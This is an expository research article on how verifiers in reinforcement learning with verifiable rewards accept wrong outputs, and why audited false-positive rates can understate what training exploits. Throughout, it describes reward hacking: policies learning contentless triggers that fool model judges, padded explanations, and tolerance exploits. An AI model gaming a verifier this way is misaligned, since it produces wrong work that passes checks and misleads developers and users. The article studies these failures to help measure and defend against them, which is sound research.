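# Natural-rate and worst-case estimates of verifier false positives

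## What does a verifier's false-positive rate measure?

In language model training, a verifier is the program or model that decides whether an output earns a reward. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts. Developers usually check a verifier on a sample of ordinary outputs and report the share of wrong ones it accepts, called its natural false-positive rate. Training repeatedly samples outputs and makes the accepted ones more likely, which can move the model toward errors that were rare or absent in the developers' sample. A worst-case estimate describes how bad the verifier's errors could become under such training. The two estimates can differ greatly, partly because the natural rate covers only ordinary outputs.

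### The training loop

The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for refining language models after their initial training, introduced the name. RLVR modifies an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores outputs with a reward model, a neural network that has learned to predict which outputs people prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function, which rewards an output if it passes a check and gives it nothing if it fails. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, credits *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) with making the approach popular. In that work, the company DeepSeek rewarded its model for mathematical answers that matched a known solution and for programs that passed a set of test cases. It did not use neural reward models for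 these tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task.

The model in training is the policy: for each prompt, a probability distribution over outputs. In one round the policy produces several outputs for the same prompt, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm compares each reward with the average of its group. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turns the comparison into an advantage for each output *i* in a group of *G*:

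$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To limit the update, the objective clips the gain from changing an output's probability beyond a set ratio and penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a reference policy, often the starting one. DeepSeek used groups of 64 outputs per question in the earlier work and 16 in the later.

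Take a group of eight. The verifier accepts two correct outputs and one of the six wrong ones, and rejects the other five. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each accepted output gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29, and each rejected one gets −0.77. The accepted error receives exactly the same push as the correct answers. A verifier without errors would have produced a mean of 0.25, an advantage of 1.73 for the two correct outputs and −0.58 for all six wrong ones. So a single false positive has turned a push of −0.58 into one of +1.29, and has weakened the push toward the right answer as well. (The convention for the standard deviation affects such figures, as *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the loss functions of these algorithms, points out. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives 1.21 and −0.72.)

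A false positive receives a larger advantage when the verifier accepts fewer of the other outputs in its group. Had the verifier accepted only the wrong output of the eight, that output's advantage would have been 2.65. If all eight outputs receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. In an idealized analysis of GRPO that holds for any binary reward, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the algorithm amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

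### Three kinds of verifier

Answer checkers extract the final answer from an output, tidy its notation and test whether it equals a reference. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, ran four of them on altered copies of known answers, some still equivalent and some deliberately made wrong. Three rejected every answer that was off by one. The fourth compares strings, then numbers, then symbolic expressions, and its numerical step tolerates a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so 10,001 passes if the reference is 10,000. This checker accepted every off-by-one answer from 10,000 upward and none below.

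A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs, so a wrong program passes if its mistake shows only on other inputs. For example, a program meant to return the largest number in a list gives the wrong result for a list of negative numbers if it starts its running maximum at zero. Only a test with such a list will reveal the error. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied such errors in MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. A later project generated roughly 105 further tests per task. A wrong program that passes the original tests will pass them every time it appears.

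Model judges are language models that read an output, usually alongside a reference answer, and return a yes or a no. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested such judges on responses with no content, including a colon, the word "Solution" and the phrase "Thought process:". Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model, judges 94.3% of cases in the VerifyBench benchmark correctly, but it accepted "Thought process:" as the answer to 90.9% of questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

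### Rate and mass

The literature uses several denominators to turn a count of false positives into a rate. The false-positive rate, P(accepted | wrong), is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. The false-positive mass, P(wrong and accepted), is the share of all outputs that are wrong and that the verifier accepts. The mass equals the rate multiplied by the share of outputs that are wrong.

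The first row of the table below comes from a real audit. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a verifier for scientific tasks that a model carries out at a command line. Two annotators checked the verifier on 100 valid and 100 invalid cases and found that it had accepted two of the invalid cases and rejected two of the valid ones. The other rows are invented and assume, as in the audit, that the verifier accepts 98% of correct outputs. In the last row, the policy often produces a trigger, which is a feature that makes the verifier accept an output whether or not it is correct.

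| Source of outputs | Outputs | Wrong | Wrong and accepted | All accepted | False-positive rate | False-positive mass | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced audit | 200 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Weak policy | 1,000 | 900 | 18 | 116 | 2% | 1.8% | 15.5% |
| Strong policy | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 884 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Policy with a trigger | 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 940 | 90% | 45% | 47.9% |

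The false-positive rate is 2% for both the weak and the strong policy, but the mass is one-ninth as large for the strong policy because that policy makes fewer errors. In the last row, the verifier is the same and only the outputs have changed.

The last column shows another fraction that goes by similar names. Zhang's "FP mass" is the share of *rewarded* outputs that fail the extra tests. Zhang likewise scores each task's leakiness as a share of the passing programs, and gives a pooled figure of 15.30% for the original tests. Gupta and Joshi repeat that figure, but their wording suggests a different denominator, the programs that the extra tests reject. For the weak policy in the table, the same counts give 15.5% as a share of passing programs and 2% as a share of rejected ones.

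A false-positive rate also depends on what counts as wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests in the main experiment and could confirm only 47.57% as wrong code. Defective extra tests, invalid test inputs, differences of convention and resource limits accounted for the rest. Gupta and Joshi note that the intended reward also involves a choice, since a correct final answer reached through invalid steps is a false positive if the reasoning is meant to be sound. Crashes can also distort the rate, so Xin counts only inputs on which the checker returned a verdict. Otherwise, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have a false-positive rate of zero.

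The rate and the mass both depend on the test answers as well as the verifier. Xin's tolerant checker accepts off-by-one answers when the reference is 10,000 or more and rejects the rest. Its overall rate on these answers is 16.0% because 206 of the 1,287 in the test had references that large. The rate would be 0% if all the references were below 10,000 and 100% if they were all at least that large.

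The dependence is less mechanical for judges that have no reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study, done outside reinforcement learning, in which the share of wrong outputs that one such verifier correctly rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them grew stronger. Its false-positive rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%, plausibly because a stronger model's mistakes look more like correct work.

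### Three claims about the worst case

If the false-positive rate depends on the source of the outputs, we may want to know the rate for the worst source. Claims described as "worst-case" can differ considerably in strength.

The weakest claim about a verifier's false positives is that it would accept at least one wrong output. Finding a single counterexample establishes this. Zhang cites an audit of two collections of programming tasks in which the verifiers for 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Gupta and Joshi explain that the higher figure is for sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and for an attacker that could keep trying; a single attempt succeeded on 18.4% of the tasks. Such results don't show whether a model in training would ever write those wrong solutions.

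The claim that one trigger works on most prompts is stronger. The contentless responses that Zhao and colleagues tried come close to doing so for several judges, and reusing them takes no skill because the same word can be submitted for any question. But how often a trigger works depends on the prompts. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the Japanese word for "Solution" as a correct answer to 77.2% of GSM8K questions but only 12.9% of questions from the AIME, a much harder mathematics competition.

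The main concern for training is whether it could reach a policy that is wrong most of the time but still gets the verifier's approval. The worst-case false-positive rate is the highest rate that any policy in a stated class could attain. It depends heavily on the class, and is close to useless if the class has no limits. For example, a policy could answer every prompt correctly except one, where the verifier accepts its error. Its false-positive rate would be 100% because the verifier accepted its only error, but the harm would be negligible.

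The false-positive mass separates the cases better. An accepted error on one prompt adds at most that prompt's share of the training set. A trigger that works on every prompt can cover most of the set if the policy produces it. The mass can also be large without a common trigger. A policy that wrote exactly the patches the attacker found on SWE-bench Verified, and wrote incorrect patches that failed the tests on every other sampled task, would have a false-positive mass of 28.5%.

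The restriction to reachable policies follows from the training loop, which rewards only outputs that the policy has sampled. An error that the verifier would accept has almost no effect on training if the policy is very unlikely to produce it. But performance can still collapse when the verifier's initial false-positive rate is very low, as *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) showed in controlled experiments.

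### Random and systematic errors

How well a natural rate carries over to other policies depends on whether the verifier's errors are random or systematic. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if it is independent of the prompt and the output, given whether the output is correct. For example, a verifier would make random errors if it reached the right verdict and then flipped it with a fixed probability. A systematic error is a function of the prompt and the output. For instance, the verifier might accept any answer close to the true one, or any text that contains a certain keyword.

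Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the random case with two constants, ρ₀ for the false-positive rate and ρ₁ for the false-negative rate, the share of correct outputs that the verifier rejects. A wrong output then earns ρ₀ on average and a correct one 1 − ρ₁, a difference of 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. If both constants are 2%, the difference is 0.96. Correct outputs earn more on average whenever it is positive. Just as important, every wrong output earns the same ρ₀, so no way of being wrong pays better than another and training has no preferred error to amplify. In this one case the false-positive rate is the same for every source of outputs, and the natural and worst-case rates coincide. (The mass still varies with how often the source is wrong.)

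Few real verifiers fit that description. A deterministic checker or test suite gives the same output the same verdict every time. In the audit of 200 cases above, the remaining errors clustered around numerical tolerance and geometric equivalence. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that an output's content, such as a spurious phrase, can raise the false-positive rate, and they treat their constants as effective averages. But a verifier with an average rate of 2% may always accept a small class of wrong answers and reject all the others, and a policy can shift its outputs toward the class that the verifier accepts.

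A systematic false positive is not always exploitable. Gupta and Joshi call it exploitable only when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The off-by-one error is completely systematic, but the policy doesn't control which prompts have answers above 10,000, and to arrive at 10,001 it usually has to do nearly all the work of finding 10,000. In contrast, the policy can output the word "Solution" on any prompt without doing any of the work.

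## How can a verifier with a low measured error rate still be exploited?

The natural false-positive rate is an average over many kinds of wrong output, weighted by how often each kind occurs. Training changes these frequencies, so the rate can rise a lot even though the verifier stays the same.

### The rate as a weighted average

Suppose we sort wrong outputs into kinds: near misses, answers to a different question, responses with no content, and so on. For a policy π, let $w_k(\pi)$ be the share of its wrong outputs that belong to kind *k*, and let $a_k$ be the share of that kind that the verifier accepts. The false-positive rate is then

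$$\mathrm{FPR}(\pi) = \sum_k w_k(\pi)\, a_k$$

The weights add up to 1 and depend on the policy, while the acceptance rates depend only on the verifier, as long as each kind is narrow enough for the verifier to treat its members alike. "Near misses" would be too broad for a checker with a numerical tolerance, because the policy could move from misses outside the tolerance to misses inside it. With a deterministic verifier, we can keep splitting the kinds until every $a_k$ is 0 or 1. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) do this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, dividing the outputs for each prompt into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. These sets stay fixed throughout training, and only how often the policy samples from each set changes.

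The false-positive rate is a weighted average of the $a_k$, so it cannot exceed the largest $a_k$. A policy reaches this maximum if all its wrong outputs are of the kind the verifier accepts most often. If the verifier's errors are random, every $a_k$ is the same, so changing the weights does not affect the rate. The prompts also limit how much the weights can change.

Egashira and colleagues recorded such a rise with a verifier that accepted any answer to an arithmetic problem whose relative error was below a threshold. Its false-positive rate climbed to nearly 1 by about step 50 of a 500-step run. They then cut the accepted interval in half, keeping only the part on one side of the true answer. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, so its initial rate was lower, but the rate still rose close to 1. The trained models, especially OLMo3-7B, did worse than with the first verifier.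 In the formula, the cut reduced the initial weight on accepted errors but left the largest $a_k$ at 100%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided interval taught the models to overestimate or underestimate systematically. A developer who compared the two verifiers by their initial rates would have chosen the worse one. Egashira and colleagues planted both errors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often a developer would make this mistake with real verifiers.

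### A worked example

Suppose developers audit 10,000 wrong outputs from the policy before training and find that the verifier accepted 50 of them, a rate of 0.5%. Suppose also that one wrong output in 100,000 contains a trigger, and that the verifier accepts 90% of the wrong outputs that contain it. The table splits the rate between wrong outputs with and without the trigger, taking 0.5% as the true natural rate. The last two columns describe a policy that always produces the trigger.

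| Kind of wrong output | Accepted | Share before training | Adds to the rate | Share if always triggered | Adds to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the trigger | 90% | 0.001% | 0.0009 points | 100% | 90 points |
| All others | 0.4991% | 99.999% | 0.4991 points | 0% | 0 points |
| Total | | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 90% |

The final rate is 180 times the audited one, although neither figure in the "Accepted" column has changed.

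The audit will probably contain no example of the trigger, since the chance that all 10,000 outputs lack it is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 0.90. Even if the trigger appeared once and the verifier accepted it, the count of false positives would only rise from 50 to 51. The developers would learn from that case only if they read the accepted outputs and noticed that one contained a feature the policy could repeat in other outputs.

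Training begins with the same policy but draws more samples from it. The runs by Egashira and colleagues generated 256 outputs per step for 500 steps, or 128,000 in total. If the policy produces the trigger once in 100,000 outputs, the chance of drawing it at least once during such a run is about 0.72, and the chance that the verifier accepts it at least once is about 0.68. This can happen without anyone labeling the outputs or looking for the trigger. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on testing verifiers before training, points out that the policy doesn't need to see the verifier's source code either.

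The figure of 0.72 depends on two simplifications. First, the calculation counts all 128,000 outputs as wrong. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the models answered about a fifth of the problems correctly at the start. If that share had stayed constant, there would have been 102,400 wrong outputs and the probability would have been 0.64. The probability would be lower still for a policy that improves quickly. Second, the calculation holds the policy fixed during sampling, whereas each update can make the trigger more or less likely before it first appears. Even after the policy has drawn a trigger once, the trigger may still fade, depending on whether the updates reinforce it.

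### What a larger audit adds

If a verifier accepts 50 of 10,000 wrong outputs, the 95% confidence interval for its natural rate is about 0.38% to 0.66%. If it accepts 5,000 of a million, the interval narrows to 0.49% to 0.51%. The larger audit estimates the same weighted average much more precisely, but neither interval shows how high the largest $a_k$ could be.

The verifier in the example has practically the same natural rate as one that makes only random errors and accepts 0.5% of every kind of wrong output, but its worst-case rate is 90% rather than 0.5%. If the two natural rates differed by the trigger's whole contribution, 0.0009 percentage points, we would need about 236 million labelled wrong outputs to make the interval narrow enough to show the difference.

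A larger audit is also more likely to include the trigger itself, which is more useful than the narrower interval. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), a paper on finding rare failures in trained agents, gives a minimum of 1/ε random trials to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. For a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 outputs, that means at least 100,000 trials, and about 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An audit of 300,000 outputs would still have a 74% chance of missing a trigger ten times rarer. An audit of any size will probably miss triggers that are rare enough, and the verifier might accept all of them even if it made no errors in the audit. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* similarly cautions that a false-positive rate of zero in its own measurements means zero on the cases generated for the test.

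Moya and colleagues prove that the verifier's feedback during training cannot, on its own, reveal errors that the audit missed. A complete log of the run, with every prompt, output, verdict and gradient, would be the same whether all the accepted outputs were correct or some were wrong, because the verifier would return the same verdicts and so produce the same updates. Any alarm computed from the log would therefore go off equally often in both cases. The proof assumes that the log contains no other information about correctness, so it doesn't apply to developers who read the outputs and judge them independently.

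An audit can also drop the natural weights and measure each $a_k$ separately. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. Their models had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that decided the outcome. The researchers could compute these features exactly, so they knew the true reward of every explanation. For each of 60 requests, they generated several kinds of probe explanations, including faithful ones, partial ones and ones padded with irrelevant features. They scored these with deliberately weakened verifiers before any training.

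One weakened verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to fix the decision, so an explanation that cited every feature would always pass. In comparisons between explanations of different quality, this verifier scored the worse one higher 20.8% of the time, and it overrated explanations on average. A four-billion-parameter model trained against it learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features. In one case late in training, the model cited eight features when three decided the outcome. The verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The audit and a short pilot run had together predicted which type of failure each verifier would produce, but they couldn't predict how much damage would follow, because the size of the effect did not replicate across models and training setups. This kind of audit also covers only the errors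 that someone thinks to probe for, such as padding, and leaves developers with no estimate of how often the verifier accepts other kinds.

### Why a small average error guarantees little

The example used an invented trigger, but mathematical results on imperfect rewards lead to the same conclusion more generally. The damage in these results is regret, which here means the accuracy of the best available policy minus the accuracy of the policy that training selects.

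Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, bound the regret of anyone who chooses the option with the highest score when the score is only a proxy. They were interested in policies learned from a fixed set of data, but their first theorem holds for any set of options. To apply it to a verifier, let $f(\pi)$ be a policy's true accuracy and $\hat f(\pi)$ the share of its outputs that the verifier accepts. Let $\pi^*$ be the most accurate policy and $\hat\pi$ the most accepted one. Then

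$$f(\pi^*) - f(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \inf_{\pi}\Big([f(\pi^*) - f(\pi)] + [f(\pi) - \hat f(\pi)]\Big) + \sup_{\pi}\Big(\hat f(\pi) - f(\pi)\Big)$$

Adding and subtracting $\hat f(\hat\pi)$ on the left-hand side of the bound gives $[f(\pi^*) - \hat f(\hat\pi)] + [\hat f(\hat\pi) - f(\hat\pi)]$. The second bracket is the overrating of $\hat\pi$, so it is at most the largest overrating of any policy. For the first bracket, $\hat f(\hat\pi) \ge \hat f(\pi)$ for every $\pi$ because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. Replacing $\hat f(\hat\pi)$ with $\hat f(\pi)$ therefore cannot lower the bracket, and adding and subtracting $f(\pi)$ then gives the first term of the bound.

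The first term of the regret bound is small if there is at least one good policy that the verifier doesn't underrate by much, while the second is small only if the verifier overrates no policy by much. If the verifier accepts every correct output, the first term is at most zero and a policy's overrating equals its false-positive mass. Regret is then at most the largest false-positive mass of any available policy, so a guarantee from this bound requires a limit on that worst case.

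Buckman and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that the regret can equal it. The running example shows how. Suppose that only two policies are available. One tries to solve each problem and succeeds 60% of the time. The verifier accepts its correct outputs and 0.5% of its errors, or 60.2% of its outputs in total. The other always produces the trigger, is never right and gets 90% of its outputs accepted. The verifier's score favours the second policy, and the regret is 0.6. The formula gives the same number: the largest overrating is 0.9 and the first term is −0.3. Yet the verifier's error on the first policy, where an audit would have measured it, was tiny. (If the first policy had solved 95% of the problems, it would have had the higher score and the regret would have been zero. A trigger is less attractive when honest attempts usually succeed.)

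In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) allow reward errors to occur in any state. In their model, an agent moves between states and observes a reward in each, but in a corrupt state the observed reward differs from the true one. One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which the agent collected points by circling in a lagoon and lost every race. For a verifier, a state corresponds to a prompt and an output, and a false positive is a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

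Their first theorem shows that, without any assumption about which rewards are corrupt, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. To prove this, they pair each world with a mirror image in which a state with true reward *r* instead has true reward 1 − *r*, and the corruption is adjusted to keep the observed rewards the same. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Over *t* steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to *t*, so a higher total in one means an equally lower total in the other. Moya and colleagues' proof about training logs uses much the same method, with two possible truths that produce the same observations.

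The second theorem is closer to the case of an audited verifier because it limits the number of corrupt states. It also makes the problem easier for the agent, which can reach every state, stay wherever it likes, and choose from plenty of high-reward states. In some worlds, the agent's average regret per step still approaches 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of states that might be corrupt, even if only two of them are. With 1,000 such states, errors in 0.2% of them can produce a regret of 0.999 out of a possible 1. The proof considers an agent that has explored every state and settled on a favourite. It then constructs a world with the same observed rewards in which the favourite has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. The result holds for an agent that maximizes observed reward and, with almost any prior beliefs, for one that treats observed reward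 only as evidence about the true reward.

### Where these results are too pessimistic

Both theorems consider the least favourable arrangement of errors. Real verifiers' errors have causes that often make them less harmful, as with the off-by-one answers that Xin's tolerant checker accepts. Everitt and colleagues defend the pessimistic view by observing that the corrupt states were also the preferred states in all their motivating examples, which would be very unlikely if the errors were scattered at random. An agent that looks for high rewards will tend to find the states where rewards are too high.

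Buckman and colleagues argue that their bound will often be close to the truth, because most tasks have an enormous number of bad policies and most policies are hard to evaluate from limited data. Language models clearly have many bad policies, since nearly every possible output is wrong. Whether they are hard to evaluate depends on the verifier. An exact comparison with a reference answer correctly rejects almost all wrong outputs, including ones that no audit contained. A model judge has no such rule for unfamiliar text, so the argument is stronger for judges than for exact comparison.

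The agent in the second theorem by Everitt and colleagues also visits every state, whereas a language model in training samples a minute fraction of its possible outputs. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that this matters even if training uses exact gradients, to which every output contributes. They compare a policy trained on a flawed reward with one trained on the true reward from the same starting point. Let *Z* be the set of outputs on which the two rewards differ. If the starting policy gives *Z* a probability of at most

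$$\pi_{0}(Z) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

then up to training time *T* the two policies never differ by more than ε in the probability of any set of outputs. Here Δ is the largest error in the reward and *B* is the maximum length of the vectors that describe the outputs. An output's direct effect on the update is proportional to its own probability, so a very rare output has almost no influence at first and needs time to gain any.

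The exponential makes this protection short-lived. With Δ and *B* equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.01, the errors' combined starting probability must be below about one in 1.1 million for *T* = 1, and below one in 24 billion for *T* = 2. The trigger in the running example is too common to meet even the first limit. The result also concerns a single prompt and a simple policy with fixed features, and *T* is time in a continuous approximation of training, so these numbers don't translate into a safe trigger frequency for a real run. Rare errors can also go unexploited when training language models. In one of the runs by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted any output containing the word "python", but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced the word during training, so the false-positive rate stayed at zero.

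Even if a policy already produces wrong responses that the verifier accepts, they do not necessarily come to dominate its outputs. Moya and colleagues simulated training on a small artificial problem, with a verifier that accepted every correct response. When half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, accuracy fell throughout. When 30% were wrong, accuracy rose and then fell. When 10% were wrong, accuracy and reward both improved for as long as the simulation ran.

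Much of the regret in the second theorem by Everitt and colleagues comes from the agent searching for the state with the highest observed reward. They therefore also studied a quantilising agent, which picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. With a suitable threshold and at most 0.1% of the states corrupt, its average regret per step is at most about 0.06. A small error rate gives a guarantee here because the agent optimizes less, and limits on how far a policy may move from its starting point rely on a similar idea. But the proof assumes that high-reward states are common, for example that at least half the states have a true reward of at least one half. Language outputs don't meet this condition. If a verifier accepts many more wrong strings than right ones, a random choice among the accepted strings will usually be wrong.

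No theory yet fits the practical case closely. Gupta and Joshi point out that random verifier errors have been analysed, but that there is no equivalent analysis of exploitable errors under algorithms such as GRPO. They think audits on fixed sets of outputs may understate how often a policy comes to produce exploitable false positives, but add that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

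## How much optimization can a natural-rate estimate cover?

The regret theorems are pessimistic partly because they put no limit on the agent's search. If training can move the policy only a limited distance, an audit of the starting policy gives a guarantee whose size depends on how we measure that distance. The guarantee applies to the false-positive mass, the share of all outputs that are wrong and accepted. We write $m_0$ for this mass under the starting policy $\pi_0$. In the running example, the audited false-positive rate is 0.5%. If we assume that the starting policy is nearly always wrong, $m_0$ is also about 0.5%, and the trigger occurs in about one output in 100,000.

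### A cap on how much likelier an output can become

Suppose that no output becomes more than *M* times likelier during training, and let *B* be the set of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. Adding up their probabilities gives

$$\pi(B) = \sum_{y \in B} \pi(y) \;\le\; M \sum_{y \in B} \pi_0(y) = M\,m_0$$

With *M* = 10, the mass can rise from 0.5% to at most 5%, and the trigger can go from one output in 100,000 to at most one in 10,000. The audit only has to estimate the combined probability of the outputs in *B*, not identify them, so the bound covers triggers that the audit missed. The bound is still subject to the audit's sampling error. The upper limit of the confidence interval in the example was 0.66%, which would allow a final mass of 6.6%. At that limit, the bound exceeds 100% once *M* reaches 152.

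The false-positive rate has no such bound, because it can reach 100% even for a policy that makes very few errors.

A quantilizer, the type of agent in Everitt and colleagues' more favourable result, stays within the cap by construction. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) had announced as an error-tolerant framework for software agents. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines a *q*-quantilizer as an agent that ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. Actions in that fraction become 1/*q* times as likely and the rest get a probability of zero, so *M* = 1/*q*. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of a policy's outputs can't make any kind of error more than ten times as likely as it was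 under the policy, however badly the score is designed.

No policy under the same cap gets a higher average score than the quantilizer. To maximize the score, we give the best-scoring output *M* times its old probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This covers the top 1/*M* of the starting distribution, which is the part a quantilizer samples from. Guaranteeing the tenfold limit for every possible set of errors also requires the tenfold cap, since the set might consist of a single output.

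The cap has to hold for whole outputs. A language model picks tokens one at a time, so a cap of 1.2 on each token would let a 100-token output become about 83 million times likelier. GRPO's clipping is weaker than a per-token cap, because it compares each new policy with a recent one instead of the starting one, and it removes the incentive to exceed the set ratio without forbidding it. Even if every update respected a ratio of 1.2, the probability of a one-token trigger could rise from one in 100,000 to near certainty in 64 updates, and the runs by Egashira and colleagues lasted 500 steps.

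### The best of *n* samples

Instead of training a policy, developers can draw *n* outputs and keep the one with the highest verifier score. The selected output can be an accepted error only if at least one of the *n* samples was, so

$$P(\text{selected output} \in B) \;\le\; 1-(1-m_0)^n \;\le\; n\,m_0$$

With a mass of 0.5%, the product on the right is 5% at *n* = 10 and reaches 100% at *n* = 200, so it guarantees nothing from there on. The middle expression is slightly tighter, but it is still 63% at *n* = 200 and over 99% at *n* = 1,000. The limit for the trigger alone is only 0.2% at *n* = 200, because the trigger is much rarer than the other accepted errors.

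These limits assume the worst about the verifier's preferences, namely that any accepted error outscores every correct answer. A verifier that only accepts or rejects has no such preference. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that draws *N* samples and submits a random one of those accepted. For a task that the model solves with probability *p*, and a verifier with true-positive rate τ and false-positive rate *f*,

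$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\tau p}{s}\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr), \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

Here *s* is the chance that the verifier accepts a sample. The bracket is the chance that it accepts at least one of the *N* samples, which tends to 1 as *N* grows. The fraction in front is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and the success rate can't exceed it. If the verifier accepts every correct output and 0.5% of the wrong ones, this ceiling is 99.7% on a task the model solves 60% of the time, 66.9% on one it solves 1% of the time, and zero on one it never solves.

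Iyengar also compares the verifier with one that has the same true-positive rate and no false positives. With *N* samples, the loss in success rate is at most *N* times the average false-positive rate over tasks. If that average is 0.5%, the loss is at most five percentage points with ten samples, so for small budgets the verifier is nearly as good as one without false positives. At 200 samples the bound reaches 100 percentage points and no longer limits the loss.

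The actual loss depends on how the model's ability varies between tasks. Suppose that a model succeeds in half of its attempts on each of 80% of tasks and never solves the other 20%, and that the verifier accepts 0.5% of wrong outputs on both groups. The false-positive mass of a single sample is 0.3%. With up to 200 samples per task, the system submits a wrong answer on 13% of tasks, while the general bound is 60%. Nearly all of these wrong answers are on tasks that the model can't solve, because it keeps sampling until the verifier accepts a wrong output or the samples run out. Such splits are realistic. In the data that Iyengar analyses, Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds in an average of 27% of attempts across 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, but almost never solves 44 of them.

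### Resampling experiments

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling for code. They used the original tests of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, and the much larger extended test suites as the standard of correctness. For most models, they drew at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Some weak models therefore couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples, because their passing solutions were correct less often than GPT-4o's unfiltered ones.

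Iyengar reports replicating the relation between ability and false positives on the same benchmarks, yet says that false-positive rates rise with the generator's ability. The two descriptions are compatible because they use different denominators. A stronger model can make so few mistakes that its passing solutions are less likely to be wrong, even if each mistake is more likely to pass the tests.

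In a second experiment, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty. Sampling carried no penalty. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the value of a correct solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, and at high enough penalties it was best to make no attempts. Although each attempt was independent of the last, the share of false positives grew with the number of attempts, because easy tasks are no longer being attempted after the first few tries and the remaining tasks are harder and more prone to false positives. The share grew steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and gradually for the Code Llama models, a difference the researchers couldn't explain.

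They assume that solutions that pass the extended tests are correct, and add that the gaps would only grow if this were untrue. However, extended tests can also reject correct solutions. Zhang audited such rejections on MBPP and could confirm that the code was wrong in fewer than half of them, so the true ceilings on that benchmark are probably higher than the measured ones.

Checking an output several times doesn't necessarily raise the ceiling. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, fooled at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote lowers the ceiling if it increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. This happened with the judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

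For a fixed verifier that answers yes or no, ordinary outputs are enough to determine the limit on gains from repeated sampling. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) used one round of verification to estimate how much each of 144 model pairs would gain if one model kept generating answers until the other accepted one. The estimates predicted the measured gains, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three.

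The prediction fails if the search becomes more selective than the audit was, as it does when a system keeps the highest-scoring of ever more samples. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, analysed this case with the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate *T* against the false-positive rate *F* as the acceptance threshold varies. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability *p*, they prove that the accuracy of best-of-*n* tends to

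$$\frac{T'(0)\,p}{T'(0)\,p + (1-p)}$$

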